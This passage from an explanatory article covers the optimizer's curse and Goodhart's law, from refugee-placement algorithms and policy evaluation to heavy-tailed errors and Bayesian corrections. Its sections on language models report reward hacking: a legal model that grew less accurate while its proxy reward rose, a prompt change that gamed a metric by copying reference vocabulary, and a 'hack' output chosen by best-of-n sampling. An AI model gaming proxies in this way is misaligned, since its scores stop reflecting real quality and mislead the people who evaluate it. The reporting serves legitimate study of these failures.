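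In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and Bryce McLaughlin tested this method on simulated refugees and 43 locations. They modelled the simulation on the American data from the 2018 study, but made each refugee's chance of finding work the sum of one number for the refugee and another for the location, so that no placement policy could help. For example, if two refugees have the numbers 0.3 and 0.1, and two locations with one place each have 0.2 and 0.1, the expected number of jobs is 0.7 whichever refugee goes where.

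In each run, a model learned from 33,000 past placements and then placed 1,000 new refugees. Gradient-boosted trees, the machine-learning method from the 2018 study, predicted that their placements would raise employment by around 60%. If 34% of refugees would have found work anyway, that means a predicted employment rate of about 54%. Two other types of model predicted smaller gains, which were just as false. The models' ranking changed in other versions of the simulation, so the experiment doesn't show that any one type is safe.

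The regret in this simulation is zero, because all placements that fill the locations are equally good. As with the firm that could have put its money in the bank, the inflated estimate does harm if an agency uses it to choose between the algorithm and an alternative such as language classes. The simulation shows that an agency could see a large predicted gain from a useless algorithm, not that real placement algorithms are useless.

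Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin also looked for this kind of evaluation in articles published in *Management Science* between 2015 and 2024. They found 55 that estimated a model from data, used it to optimise a decision, and reported an improvement. All but two used a model to calculate the improvement, and 35 used the same model they had used to choose the decision. The survey covers only one journal and only articles that reported an improvement, so the proportions may be different elsewhere.

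### Why accuracy and sample splitting don't prevent the error

Twenty-five of the articles cited the model's accuracy to support their estimates, and 19 cited its stability, meaning that it gave similar results on different samples. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin construct examples in which a model is accurate and stable but the gain it predicts is false.

Suppose the benefit of a drug rises steadily from 0 at no dose to 1 at 99% of the maximum dose, then drops back to 0 at the maximum. An analyst has unlimited data from patients who took random doses, and fits a straight line through the origin. The line has a slope of 0.995 and a mean squared error of only 0.003, because it is badly wrong only for the highest 1% of doses. The line is highest at the maximum dose, so the analyst chooses that dose, expecting a benefit of 0.995, but the actual benefit is 0.

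Splitting the data wouldn't help the analyst, because the error comes from misspecification, not chance. A line fitted to the second part of the data would have the same slope and predict the same benefit.

The problem can also arise when the model can represent the truth. Suppose a refugee's outcome is *b* times a characteristic *x* that averages zero, and the location makes no difference. Almost all past refugees went to location B, so the data show clearly that the outcome is *bx* in B but contain little information about location A. The analyst's model includes one effect of *x* that applies everywhere and another that applies only in B. The data determine the sum of these two effects but barely distinguish between them.

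Analysts often use ridge regression to keep such estimates stable. It penalises the sum of the squared effects. A single effect of *b* has a penalty of b², while two effects of *b*/2 have a total penalty of b²/2, so the model splits the effect in half. It therefore predicts *bx*/2 in location A, where the true value is *bx*. This makes A look better than B for a refugee with a negative *x*. If *x* has a standard normal distribution, the model predicts that sending these people to A will produce a gain of about 0.2*b*, averaged over all refugees, although moving them has no effect.

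A model trained on a fresh sample splits the effect in the same way, so it estimates the same false gain. In the proof, this error persists as the dataset grows because location A's share of refugees shrinks. If that share stayed fixed, enough data would eventually correct the model. The examples show that accuracy, stability and sample splitting can't guarantee a correct estimate, but they don't show how often real estimates are wrong.

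### Evaluating a policy without relying on its predictions

Inverse probability weighting estimates the value of a policy from observed outcomes alone. It uses only the refugees whom the agency happened to send where the algorithm would have sent them. Each refugee's weight is one divided by the probability of that placement, so someone who had a 2% chance of going there counts as 50 people.

The method requires past placements to be random, at least among refugees with the same recorded characteristics, and the analyst has to know or estimate the probability of each placement. Every placement that the algorithm recommends must have had some chance of happening. One refugee's placement also must not affect another's employment, but it might if refugees compete for the same jobs. The algorithm must have learned from data that aren't used to evaluate it.

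Even when all of this is true, the estimates can be very imprecise. With 1,000 refugees and 43 equally common locations, only about 23 refugees would have gone where the algorithm recommends. If a third of them found work, the 95% interval would extend about 19 percentage points either way. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin consider medium-sized datasets the most dangerous because they are large enough to train a model that looks accurate, but too small for a precise check that doesn't depend on the model.

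Analysts can reduce the noise by combining the observed outcomes with a model. In augmented inverse probability weighting, the estimated value of a policy is

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat\mu_i(g_i) + \frac{\mathbf{1}(A_i = g_i)}{\pi_i}\big(Y_i - \hat\mu_i(g_i)\big)\right].$$

Here g_i is the location recommended for refugee *i*, A_i is the actual location, π_i is the probability of that placement, Y_i is 1 if the refugee found work and 0 if not, and μ̂ is the model's prediction. The indicator **1** equals 1 when the two locations match and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model predicts a 50% chance of work for each of 100 refugees. Ten of them went to their recommended location, each having had a 10% chance of being placed there, and three of the ten found work. The model's prediction was 20 points too high for these ten, so the estimate for the whole group falls from 50% to 30%.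 In large samples, the estimate is correct if either the probabilities or the model's predictions are right.

*Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026) applied both methods to the American data from the 2018 study and to a newer dataset with different models. About 34% of the refugees in each dataset had found work. The table gives the estimated gains in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

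| Method | Original data | Newer data |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own predictions | 13.2 | 8.4 |
| Inverse probability weighting | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) |
| Augmented weighting | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |

They also tried grouping small locations together, estimating the placement probabilities, and placing refugees one at a time as they arrived. Every version gave a gain, ranging from 1.6 to 20.7 points, and they concluded that the winner's curse did not produce the original estimate. These results make it less likely that the gain is entirely false, but the versions reuse the same refugees, so they aren't independent confirmations. The intervals for the original data also include both no gain and a gain well above the model's prediction.

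Bansak and colleagues suggest that their models avoided the curse because they pull predictions towards the average, and so may have understated how much location matters. The ridge regression example shows that pulling predictions this way can also make locations appear to differ when they don't, so the direction of the bias has to be checked in each case.

Inverse probability weighting can also fail more often when the probabilities are estimated. Li (2026), in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, tested several evaluation methods on policies that treat a fixed share of people, such as the 20% of customers most likely to respond to an offer. Replacing the exact probabilities with estimates raised the failure rate of inverse probability weighting from 6.3% of test settings to between 37% and 63%, but hardly changed the failure rate of the augmented method.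 Li simulated the past decisions in all of these tests, so the rates may be different with real records.

### Promised and obtained gains in a randomised trial

A randomised trial can measure what a policy achieves without modelling unobserved outcomes. In *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial*, Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2026) report on 2,000 refugee cases in Switzerland, each an individual or a family. Between January 2020 and June 2023, a computer randomly assigned each case a canton recommendation that was either made by an algorithm or drawn at random under the same quotas. Neither the refugees nor the officers who made the final placements knew which kind of recommendation each case had received.

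Over the next three years, refugees in the control group worked in 22.3% of months. The algorithm raised this share by 2.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 4.33. The gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

The 2018 study predicted that optimised placement in Switzerland would raise employment in the third year by 11 percentage points. The closest figure from the trial is 4.6 points, with an interval from 0.8 to 8.5. The difference can't all be attributed to the optimizer's curse, because the trial tested a different policy. Its algorithm had to keep each canton's mix of national origins fixed, place people as they arrived, and work with less information about them.

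Bansak and colleagues also compare the trial's results with predictions for the actual placements. For refugees placed in 2022 and 2023, the models predicted a gain of 3.0 points, and the measured gain was 3.9, with an interval from 1.1 to 6.7. For those placed in 2020 and 2021, the models also predicted a gain, but the measured effect was indistinguishable from zero. They think the pandemic changed the labour market so much that patterns in the earlier data no longer held. They had not planned this comparison between years in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

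### Correcting the promised value

In some problems, the agent can observe what every action would have earned. For example, past returns show how any portfolio would have performed, as long as the investor's own trades would not have moved prices. The agent can then choose a portfolio using part of its data and score it on the rest without needing a model. The score is an unbiased estimate of the portfolio's expected performance if the held-out data come from the same distribution as future outcomes.

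Cross-validation repeats this process, holding out a different part of the data each time, and averages the scores. It can be misleading when data are scarce. In the simulation with 100 options, Gupta and colleagues held out one of the three measurements at a time and got an average estimate of −1.86, but the agent obtained 2.97. An analyst who trusted this estimate would reject every option and obtain 0. The estimate is close to the −1.87 that an agent with only two measurements per option would obtain, but the agent in the simulation has three.

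Gupta and colleagues avoid holding out data by estimating the disappointment and subtracting it from the promised value. Their correction uses the way the promised value responds to noise. Let σ be the standard deviation of the errors in the agent's estimates. A tiny increase in σ hardly changes which options the agent accepts, so the promised value rises only because the errors on those options get larger. This means that

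$$E[\text{disappointment}] = \sigma \times \frac{d\,E[\text{promised value}]}{d\sigma}.$$

In the example, σ is about 0.816 and the promised value rises at a rate of 18.85. Their product gives a disappointment of about 15.4, the same as in the simulation. The agent can't calculate this rate exactly without knowing the true values, but it can estimate the rate from how the best solution responds to small changes in its inputs. The resulting estimate of the obtained value averaged 2.95, close to the true 2.97.

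The correction requires unbiased estimates with roughly normal errors of known size, and an objective that adds up the value of each option. It is most reliable when there are many options and few constraints linking them. In a case study of ambulance dispatch using records of cardiac arrests in Ontario, the correction was more accurate than cross-validation when the problem was large enough.

Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, developed a correction for a wider range of objectives, which also covers decisions with constraints. For example, suppose an agent has *n* observations with variance σ² and predicts the next one using their average, to minimise the expected squared error. The average squared error is σ²(1 − 1/n) within the sample but σ²(1 + 1/n) for a new observation. The agent can therefore correct its estimate of the expected error by adding 2σ²/n,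 using the sample to estimate σ².

The new criterion was tested on a portfolio of 40 assets with 100 observations, where the task was to choose how cautious an optimiser should be. The uncorrected estimate overstated the portfolios' performance, and five-fold cross-validation understated it. The new criterion followed the true values closely enough to identify the best setting. Holding out one observation at a time was about as accurate, but it required solving 100 extra optimisation problems.

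The criterion assumes that the observations are independent draws from one distribution, and that the agent knows how well any decision would do under any outcome. It also assumes that the decision responds smoothly to the data, because it relies on an approximation that is accurate for small errors. In the refugee problem, the agent doesn't know how well every decision would do, since nobody knows whether a refugee would have found work in another location. A model has to fill in those missing outcomes, and Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin argue that existing corrections don't remove the errors that a misspecified or regularised model makes.

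## When does harder optimisation of an estimate lower true utility?

Comparing more options usually raises the true utility an agent obtains, even if its estimates are noisy. But if very large errors are much more common than very large true values, comparing more options eventually lowers its true utility, until it does little better than it would by choosing at random. If bad options also tend to have larger errors than good ones, it can do worse than random.

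### Acting on a proxy

Suppose the agent sees only the proxy utility U of each option, and call its error X:

$$U = V + X.$$

For example, a company that hires the applicant with the highest interview score acts as if interviews measured ability exactly. In other words, its estimated distribution puts all the probability on an error of zero. The promised value is the U of the chosen option, the obtained value is its V, and the disappointment is its X.

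Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which optimising a proxy can break its relationship with the goal, building on an earlier list by Garrabrant:

- Regressional Goodhart: a high U is partly due to a high X, so choosing a high U also selects for error. The optimizer's curse is an example.
- Extremal Goodhart: extreme values of U occur in unusual conditions, where the usual relationship between U and V no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds above its design limit.
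- Causal Goodhart: the agent's own action changes the relationship. If a teacher trains pupils in exam technique, their marks become a worse guide to what they know.
- Adversarial Goodhart: other agents with their own goals exploit the proxy. In a possibly untrue story about colonial India, the British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

Random estimation error produces regressional effects, and misspecification can produce extremal ones. Causal and adversarial effects also involve a wrong belief if the agent fails to predict how its action will change the world or how other people will respond. An official who foresaw the cobra farms would have valued the reward scheme less. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that a causal effect can occur even if the agent understood the original relationship perfectly, because the action changes that relationship.

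### Normal errors

Suppose an agent estimates each option's utility as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. V and X are independent, and each has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The agent takes the option with the highest U out of 1,000. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24, and U has a standard deviation of √2, so the highest U averages 3.24 × √2 = 4.58. Since V and X have the same distribution, each makes up half of this on average. The agent therefore expects 4.58 on average but obtains 2.29. An agent that could see V directly would obtain 3.24.

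| Number of options | Promised | Obtained | Attainable | Disappointment | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 | 2.72 | 1.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 4.86 | 3.44 | 1.42 |

Disappointment and regret both grow with the number of options, but so does the obtained value. The agent always gets 71% of the attainable value, and searching less to limit its regret would only reduce the value it obtains. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* credits Garrabrant with observing that picking the option with the highest proxy value is still the best strategy in cases like this.

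The regret in the table is relative to an agent that knows V. If U is the only evidence, no agent can do better than pick the option with the highest U, so regret relative to the best choice given that evidence is zero.

### Errors with heavy tails

Now let X have a standard Cauchy distribution. Its graph is also bell-shaped, but extreme values are so common that it has no mean or variance. An error above 100 occurs about once in 314 draws, whereas a standard normal variable exceeds 5 only about once in 3.5 million draws.

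| Number of options | Attainable | Obtained, normal error | Obtained, Cauchy error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 6 | 1.27 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 0.006 |

With Cauchy errors, the value the agent obtains peaks at about 0.45, when it has six options. With 1,000 options, it does almost exactly as well as it would by choosing at random. Half the time, the highest of its 1,000 estimates is above 460, and nearly all of that is error.

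When U is very large, an option worth 2 must have almost as large an error as an option worth 0, and the two errors are almost equally likely under a Cauchy distribution. A very high U is therefore weak evidence about V. For large *u*, the average V of options with U = *u* is about 2/*u*. The highest of *n* estimates grows in proportion to *n*, and averaging 2/*u* over its distribution gives an obtained value of about 2π/*n*, which falls as the agent considers more options.

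The average true utility V is highest, at about 0.75, for options with a moderate estimate U of about 2.5. It falls to 0.20 when U is 10 and 0.02 when U is 100. An agent that knew the error distribution could choose an option with a U near 2.5 and obtain about 0.75 on average. That is still far below the attainable 3.24, because the agent can't identify the best options from U.

### What the theorems prove

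*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) explains how normal and heavy-tailed errors differ by comparing the ways a high estimate U can arise as the sum of true utility V and error X. Suppose U is 10. If V and X are both standard normal, a split of 5 and 5 is about 70 billion times as likely as a split of 10 and 0. But if both have a heavy-tailed density proportional to 1/(1 + x⁴), 10 and 0 is about 39 times as likely as 5 and 5. With heavy tails, a very high U usually consists of one extreme value and one ordinary value, and the extreme one is more likely to be whichever of V and X has the heavier tail.

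They model optimisation as keeping only the options with U above a threshold *t* and then raising *t* without limit. V and X must be independent. If X is subexponential (a slightly stronger property than being heavy-tailed), and its tail is heavier than V's by somewhat more than a linear factor, then

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} E[V \mid U \ge t] = E[V].$$

The options that pass an extreme threshold are then no better on average than all the options together. If the error's tail is lighter than exponential, as with normal or bounded errors, and V has no upper limit, their average V instead grows without limit as the threshold rises. When both tails are heavy but V's is much heavier, options pass the threshold almost entirely because their V is high.

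*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies the correlation between the proxy and the goal among the options with the highest proxy values. It calls Goodhart's law weak if further optimisation becomes useless for the goal, and strong if it becomes harmful. To pass a proxy threshold *t*, an option worth *v* needs an error of at least *t* − *v*, so worse options need larger errors. Whether the law is weak or strong depends largely on how far errors typically exceed the minimum needed.

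Exponentially distributed errors produce the weak form. The average amount by which U exceeds a high threshold is then the same for every option that passes, whatever its V, so a higher U among those options gives no information about V. If true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the average error is 0.1, the average V of the options that pass levels off at 0.9 as the threshold rises.

If the errors follow a power law, the average overshoot is proportional to the error an option needed in order to pass. Worse options need larger errors to pass, so they overshoot by more. The correlation between U and V among the top options therefore becomes negative, which is the strong form of the effect.

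A proxy can be very accurate on average and still have this problem. Suppose true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, every error is at least 0.01, and the chance of an error above *x* is (0.01/*x*)^2.5. The average error is then less than 0.02, and the correlation between U and V over all options is 0.999.

| Options kept, ranked by U | Average true value |
|---|---|
| all | 0.50 |
| top 5% | 0.97 |
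| top 0.7% | 0.98 |
| top 0.02% | 0.88 |
| top 4 in a million | 0.64 |
| top 4 in 100 million | 0.52 |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on selection. If the overall correlation between the estimate and true utility is ρ, choosing a smaller fraction than √(ρ⁻² − 1) may be counterproductive. The limit is the top 48% for a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14% for 0.99. This is too strict as a general rule. In the power-law example, selection would stop at about the top 5%, although choosing the top 0.7% is slightly better. With normal errors, selection should never stop.

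A falling correlation between U and V among the top options isn't a sign that harder optimisation is lowering V either. In the example with 1,000 options and normal errors, the correlation is 0.71 over all options but only 0.25 among the top 0.1%. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the correlation among the top options tends to zero, very slowly, as selection gets stricter, yet V keeps rising.

### Why independent errors can't make selection worse than chance

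If errors are independent of true values, then choosing options above a threshold is never worse on average than choosing at random. The proof takes one line. Consider only the options whose error is some fixed number *x*. They pass the threshold if V is above *t* − *x*, so

$$E[V \mid U > t,\ X = x] = E[V \mid V > t - x] \ge E[V].$$

A cut-off that removes only the lowest values can't reduce the average. This is true for every error *x*, so it is also true on average. The same reasoning applies to taking the highest of *n* estimates, because among options with the same error, those with a higher V are more likely to have the highest estimate.

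Thomas and Kwa call it "catastrophic Goodhart" when the whole gain from selection disappears. A reader's comment on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* objects that this outcome isn't very bad, because it is no worse than not optimising. The objection seems right if the alternative is a random choice from the same options. But an agent that gives up a good safe alternative because of one inflated estimate can lose a lot, even if the errors are independent.

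### Errors that depend on true values

An agent that picks the option with the highest estimate can do worse than chance if the estimates of bad options have larger errors. In an example from Arbital, five actions are worth $10 each, and their estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of $2. Another five are worth −$20 each, and their errors have a standard deviation of $100. Every estimate is unbiased, but the highest one belongs to a bad action about 90% of the time. The agent therefore obtains about −$17 on average, compared with −$5 if it chose at random.

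The harm can also appear only after a period of improvement. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a text generator with three possible outputs:

| Output | How often the generator produces it | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| hack | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The correlation between proxy and quality is 0.88, so the proxy looks reliable in ordinary use. If the agent draws several outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, average quality rises from 0.743 with one draw to 0.844 with four. With more draws, the rare hack is more likely to appear, and the agent then keeps it because it always has the highest proxy score. From 19 draws onwards, average quality is lower than with a single draw, and with 100 draws it is 0.47.

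The average V of the options that pass the threshold can fall without limit as the threshold rises. Thomas and Kwa set their readers the exercise of finding errors that average zero at every true value but have this effect. In one solution, good options have no error, and an option worth −*v* has an error of plus or minus (*v*² + *v*), with equal chances. An option worth −3 then has a proxy value of either 9 or −15. If the density of true values is proportional to e^(−|v|), the average V of the options that pass is 0.67 at a threshold of 1, −1.3 at 4, and −3.9 at 9. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that V can fall without limit even if the errors have the same variance at every true value, as long as worse options have heavier-tailed errors.

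Thomas and Kwa consider independence unrealistic in practice. They expect more complicated plans to have larger effects on the world and to be harder to evaluate, although some very good plans, such as formal proofs, are easy to check. A reviewer of their post goes further and argues that random noise is a poor model of the error. People worry about Goodhart's law, the reviewer argues, because a proxy behaves differently in different circumstances. For example, smiling faces usually indicate happy people, but not in a world full of artificial faces.

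Harder optimisation can lower true utility even when the agent is wrong about only one number. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen. The designer knew the user's original taste but badly underestimated how quickly it would drift. Across 100,000 randomly drawn versions of the system, the designer's measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's actual satisfaction. The version that scored highest on the designer's measure scored 61,099 on it but only 986 on actual satisfaction, while the best version would have scored 56,539 on actual satisfaction.

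The scoring rule exaggerates the loss. A perfect match between content and taste scores 100,000 in a round, while a mismatch of 0.1 scores about 100, so a small error loses nearly all of the possible score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the example suggestive rather than compelling.

### Simulations with uneven errors

Errors can be heavy-tailed even if the error on each action is normal. The *AISC team report* describes simulations in which some actions are much harder to evaluate than others. Each action has a normal error with mean zero, but the standard deviation of that error is drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 0.3. The error on a randomly chosen action exceeds five times the standard deviation of errors across all actions about once in 440 cases. If every action had the same error spread, this would happen about once in 3.5 million cases.

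The team calculated the average true value V for each estimate U, once with V spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5 and once with V following a standard normal distribution. In both cases, the average V was highest at a moderate U and fell back towards zero, the overall average, at very high U. This is because a very high estimate is strong evidence that the action is hard to evaluate, and so weak evidence that it is good.

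In another simulation, the errors cluster tightly around −1, 0 and 1. If the true values lie between −0.5 and 0.5, an action with a U of 0.4 is usually worth 0.4, but one with a U of 0.6 is usually worth −0.4, because its error is probably 1. The average V then rises again to nearly 0.5 as U approaches 1.5. The team calls this pattern "Goodhart's rollercoaster". The result about independent errors still holds, because it covers all options above a threshold, not those at one particular U. Together, the options with a U above 0.6 are still worth slightly more than average.

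The team also simulated a mixture of "safe" actions, whose proxy values (U) track their true values (V) closely, and "unsafe" ones, whose proxy values are almost uninformative. Most of the actions with the highest U were unsafe, so the average V fell there. An agent that knew which actions were unsafe could avoid them, but one that assumed the wrong error distribution might not.

These simulations show which error distributions produce a peak, but not how common such distributions are. Language models provide some measurements.

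### Reward over-optimisation in language models

Developers often train a language model by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model's score is a proxy utility, and the true utility is how people would judge the answers themselves.

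The classic measurements are from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). They used a "gold" reward model in place of human judgement so they could measure true utility. According to the summary in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), strong optimisation of the proxy eventually lowered the gold reward, both in reinforcement learning and in best-of-*n* sampling, where the system draws *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

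They measured optimisation pressure by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised model's answers and those of the original model. For best-of-*n* sampling, this divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so picking the best of 1,000 answers gives about 5.9 nats. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes their finding that the gold reward first grows roughly as the square root of the divergence, then peaks and declines.

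Independent normal errors would produce the initial growth but not the decline. If V and X are independent and standard normal, U has a variance of 2, and shifting its distribution upwards by *s* gives a divergence of *s*²/4. With a divergence budget of K, the agent can therefore raise the average U by 2√K. Half of that increase is in V, so true utility would keep growing in proportion to √K. The measured decline means that the errors have heavier tails, depend on the true values, or both.

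*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* points out that the location of the peak must depend on how many human comparisons the reward model learned from. The shape of the curve can vary too. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) reports that Khalaf and colleagues (2025) found four possible patterns for methods that select among a model's answers: steady improvement, improvement followed by decline, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. Even a large error does no harm if the proxy overrates every answer by the same amount, because the ranking is still correct.

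*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that newer methods that learn directly from human comparisons, without a separate reward model, also get worse at high divergence.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a clear case in a model trained on legal reasoning. Between training steps 15 and 45 of 476, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while the number of correct answers to 84 held-out questions fell from 42 to 28. In a comparison on 320 held-out examples, training turned 141 correct answers into wrong ones and only 4 wrong answers into correct ones. The answers became 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon.

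Training made the model less accurate, which independent errors can't explain if training works like selecting answers with high rewards. Thomas and Kwa caution that training doesn't work exactly like that, so the drop in accuracy doesn't rule out independent errors. A direct dependence is still the more natural explanation, since the proxy rewarded answers that looked like good legal writing whether or not they were right.

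Optimising a prompt can have the same effect as training. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites a 2026 case in which a change to a prompt raised a score from 23.1% to 80.0%. The score measured how well the model's explanations matched a reference. The model had only copied the reference's vocabulary and was no more precise at identifying defects.

### Does limiting divergence prevent the harm?

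Developers commonly add a penalty for divergence from the original model, in the hope that the reward model is accurate near the answers it learned from. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa et al., 2024) proves that this can fail if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the chance that an answer from the original model has an error above *x* is 1/*x*², so that it gives an answer with an error above a million once in a trillion times. A policy that gives such answers one time in a thousand, and otherwise behaves like the original model, raises the average reward by more than 1,000 but diverges from the original by only about 0.02 nats.

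The policy's true utility hardly changes unless those rare answers are extremely good or bad. By contrast, *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that when errors are light-tailed and independent of true values, relaxing the penalty lets the best policy reach arbitrarily high true utility. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured were consistent with light-tailed errors, so their theorem about heavy-tailed errors describes a risk for other sources of reward more than it explains the declines already observed.

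Best-of-*n* sampling exploits rare errors much less efficiently. With a billion draws, it has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a one-in-a-trillion answer. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that the reward from best-of-*n* sampling grows no faster than a power of ln *n* if the chance of a reward above *x* falls at least as fast as e^(−x^θ) for some positive θ. This condition allows fairly heavy tails but excludes power laws, such as the tails of the Cauchy distribution. The bound limits only the proxy reward, so true utility can still fall. In the example with three outputs, no proxy score is above 0.64, but best-of-*n* still makes the results worse than chance.

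### Should there be a fixed limit on optimisation?

Maier, Maier and David argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) that developers should limit how far they optimise general-purpose AI systems. They reason that a trained model never satisfies its training objective exactly, and that the objective is only a proxy for what the developer wants. Whether further optimisation helps or harms depends on the tails of the resulting error, which nobody can measure without writing down the true goal, and nobody can do that. They conclude that developers can't know in advance where further optimisation starts to do harm, and should therefore stop training early, with a safety margin, or restrict the model's capacity. They also argue that optimising past that point could lead to a loss of human control, but this claim requires further assumptions about how capable systems behave.

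Errors are inevitable, but they don't always produce a breaking point. Normally distributed errors never do, and neither does an error that is the same for every option. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems cover only specific families of distributions. Their claim that harmful optimisation is a "plausible default" rests instead on a judgement about which errors are likely. They argue that a proxy for human preferences leaves many things unmeasured, and that the error can grow along any of them.

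Limiting optimisation can also reduce true utility. With normal errors, an agent that stops at 10 options instead of 1,000 obtains a true utility of 1.09 instead of 2.29. Nobody can know that a chosen limit is below the point where more optimisation starts to lower true utility unless they can locate that point in advance. In the example with three outputs, a limit of 4 draws would be ideal, but a limit of 100 would be much worse than not optimising at all.

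Developers can measure true utility on a sample of cases as optimisation proceeds and stop when it begins to fall, so they may not need to know in advance when that will happen. In *Better Call Reward*, the decline was visible after less than a tenth of the training. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes testing, before deployment, how well a reward model's highest scores agree with independently verified results.

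The argument for limiting optimisation is strongest when no one can judge the true utility of the most extreme options before the agent acts on them. If the harm is irreversible, or the best-scoring plans are too complicated for anyone to evaluate, a decline in true utility may become visible only when it is too late to stop it. Optimising too much may then cause unlimited losses, whereas optimising too little forgoes the value of the better options the agent never finds.

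## Does Bayesian reasoning remove the loss?

A Bayesian agent treats the proxy as evidence about each action's true utility and takes the action with the highest posterior mean. If it does this with the ideal distribution, it has no regret and, on average, no disappointment. If its distribution is wrong, it may expect less utility than an agent that treats the proxy as the true utility, but still choose the same action.

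### What the ideal distribution achieves

Let h(a) be the expected true utility of action *a* under the ideal distribution P, once the agent has seen the proxy values:

$$h(a) = E_P[V(a) \mid U].$$

An agent that picks the action with the highest h has no regret, because no one with the same information can do better. Unlike U, h is also right on average at the action that maximises it. The *AISC team report* calls this the sense in which "Bayes beats Goodhart".

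*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives an example in which the correction also improves the choice. True values have a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and each proxy value is either 10 too high or 10 too low, with equal probability. An option with a proxy value of 10.5 is almost certainly worth 0.5, because a true value of 20.5 is practically impossible. By the same reasoning, an option with a proxy value of −8 is worth 2. When choosing from ten such options, an agent that takes the proxy values at face value expects about 11.1 on average and obtains 1.12. A Bayesian agent expects and obtains 1.54, as much as it would get if it could see the true values.

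Luke Muehlhauser recommends the same correction in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. In one of his cases, a charity evaluator is sceptical of a claim that a project to reduce the risk of AI causing human extinction has an astronomical expected value. Muehlhauser thinks some scepticism is justified. Suppose the values of projects have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and an analyst values this one at 1,000 with an error whose standard deviation is 1,000. If both distributions are normal, the shrinkage formula gives the analyst's figure a weight of about one in a million, and the evaluator should expect the project to be worth about 1.001.

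That answer depends heavily on the normal prior, under which a project worth 1,000 is practically impossible. A prior that allowed for rare, extremely valuable projects would shrink the figure much less. Several readers of Muehlhauser's post raised this kind of problem. One asked where the prior should come from if the same person produces it by the same methods as the estimates. Another objected that the correction only replaces one set of estimates with another, which could be wrong in the same way.

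### Doubt about the goal itself

In *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, Armstrong (2019) applies the idea to an AI system whose designers can't fully define what they want. He proposes that they give the system their best guess at the goal and a model of how wrong that guess might be.

In Armstrong's example, a robot crosses a grid to reach a flag. It loses 1 point for every turn it takes and 100 points for running over a baby. Given only these penalties, it avoids the baby but smashes some vases that its designers also valued. Armstrong proposes that the robot treat the baby as one example of the things people value. From other labelled examples, it learns that people value about one object in six, and that each valued object is worth 10 points. It then chooses a nine-turn route on which it runs over two unknown objects, with an expected score of −9 − 10 ×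 2/6, or about −12.3.

The benefit of the robot's caution depends on how accurately it estimates what it doesn't know. If people actually value one object in three, the same route has an expected score of −15.7, and a longer route that runs over only one object would have a higher expected score.

Armstrong's *All I know is Goodhart* (2019) considers an agent that knows its proxy, U, but almost nothing about the proxy's error. The agent believes that, for every action, errors of *x* and −*x* are equally likely. The errors then average zero, so the expected true utility of each action equals its proxy value. Maximising the proxy is still the best the agent can do, even though it knows the proxy is imperfect.

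This kind of symmetry is a stronger assumption than unbiasedness. If estimates are unbiased, their errors average zero among options with the same true value, but the highest estimate still tends to be too high. Armstrong assumes that errors average zero among options with the same proxy value, so a high proxy value doesn't suggest an overestimate. An agent that believes this expects no optimizer's curse, and if there is one, the agent will on average get less utility than it expects.

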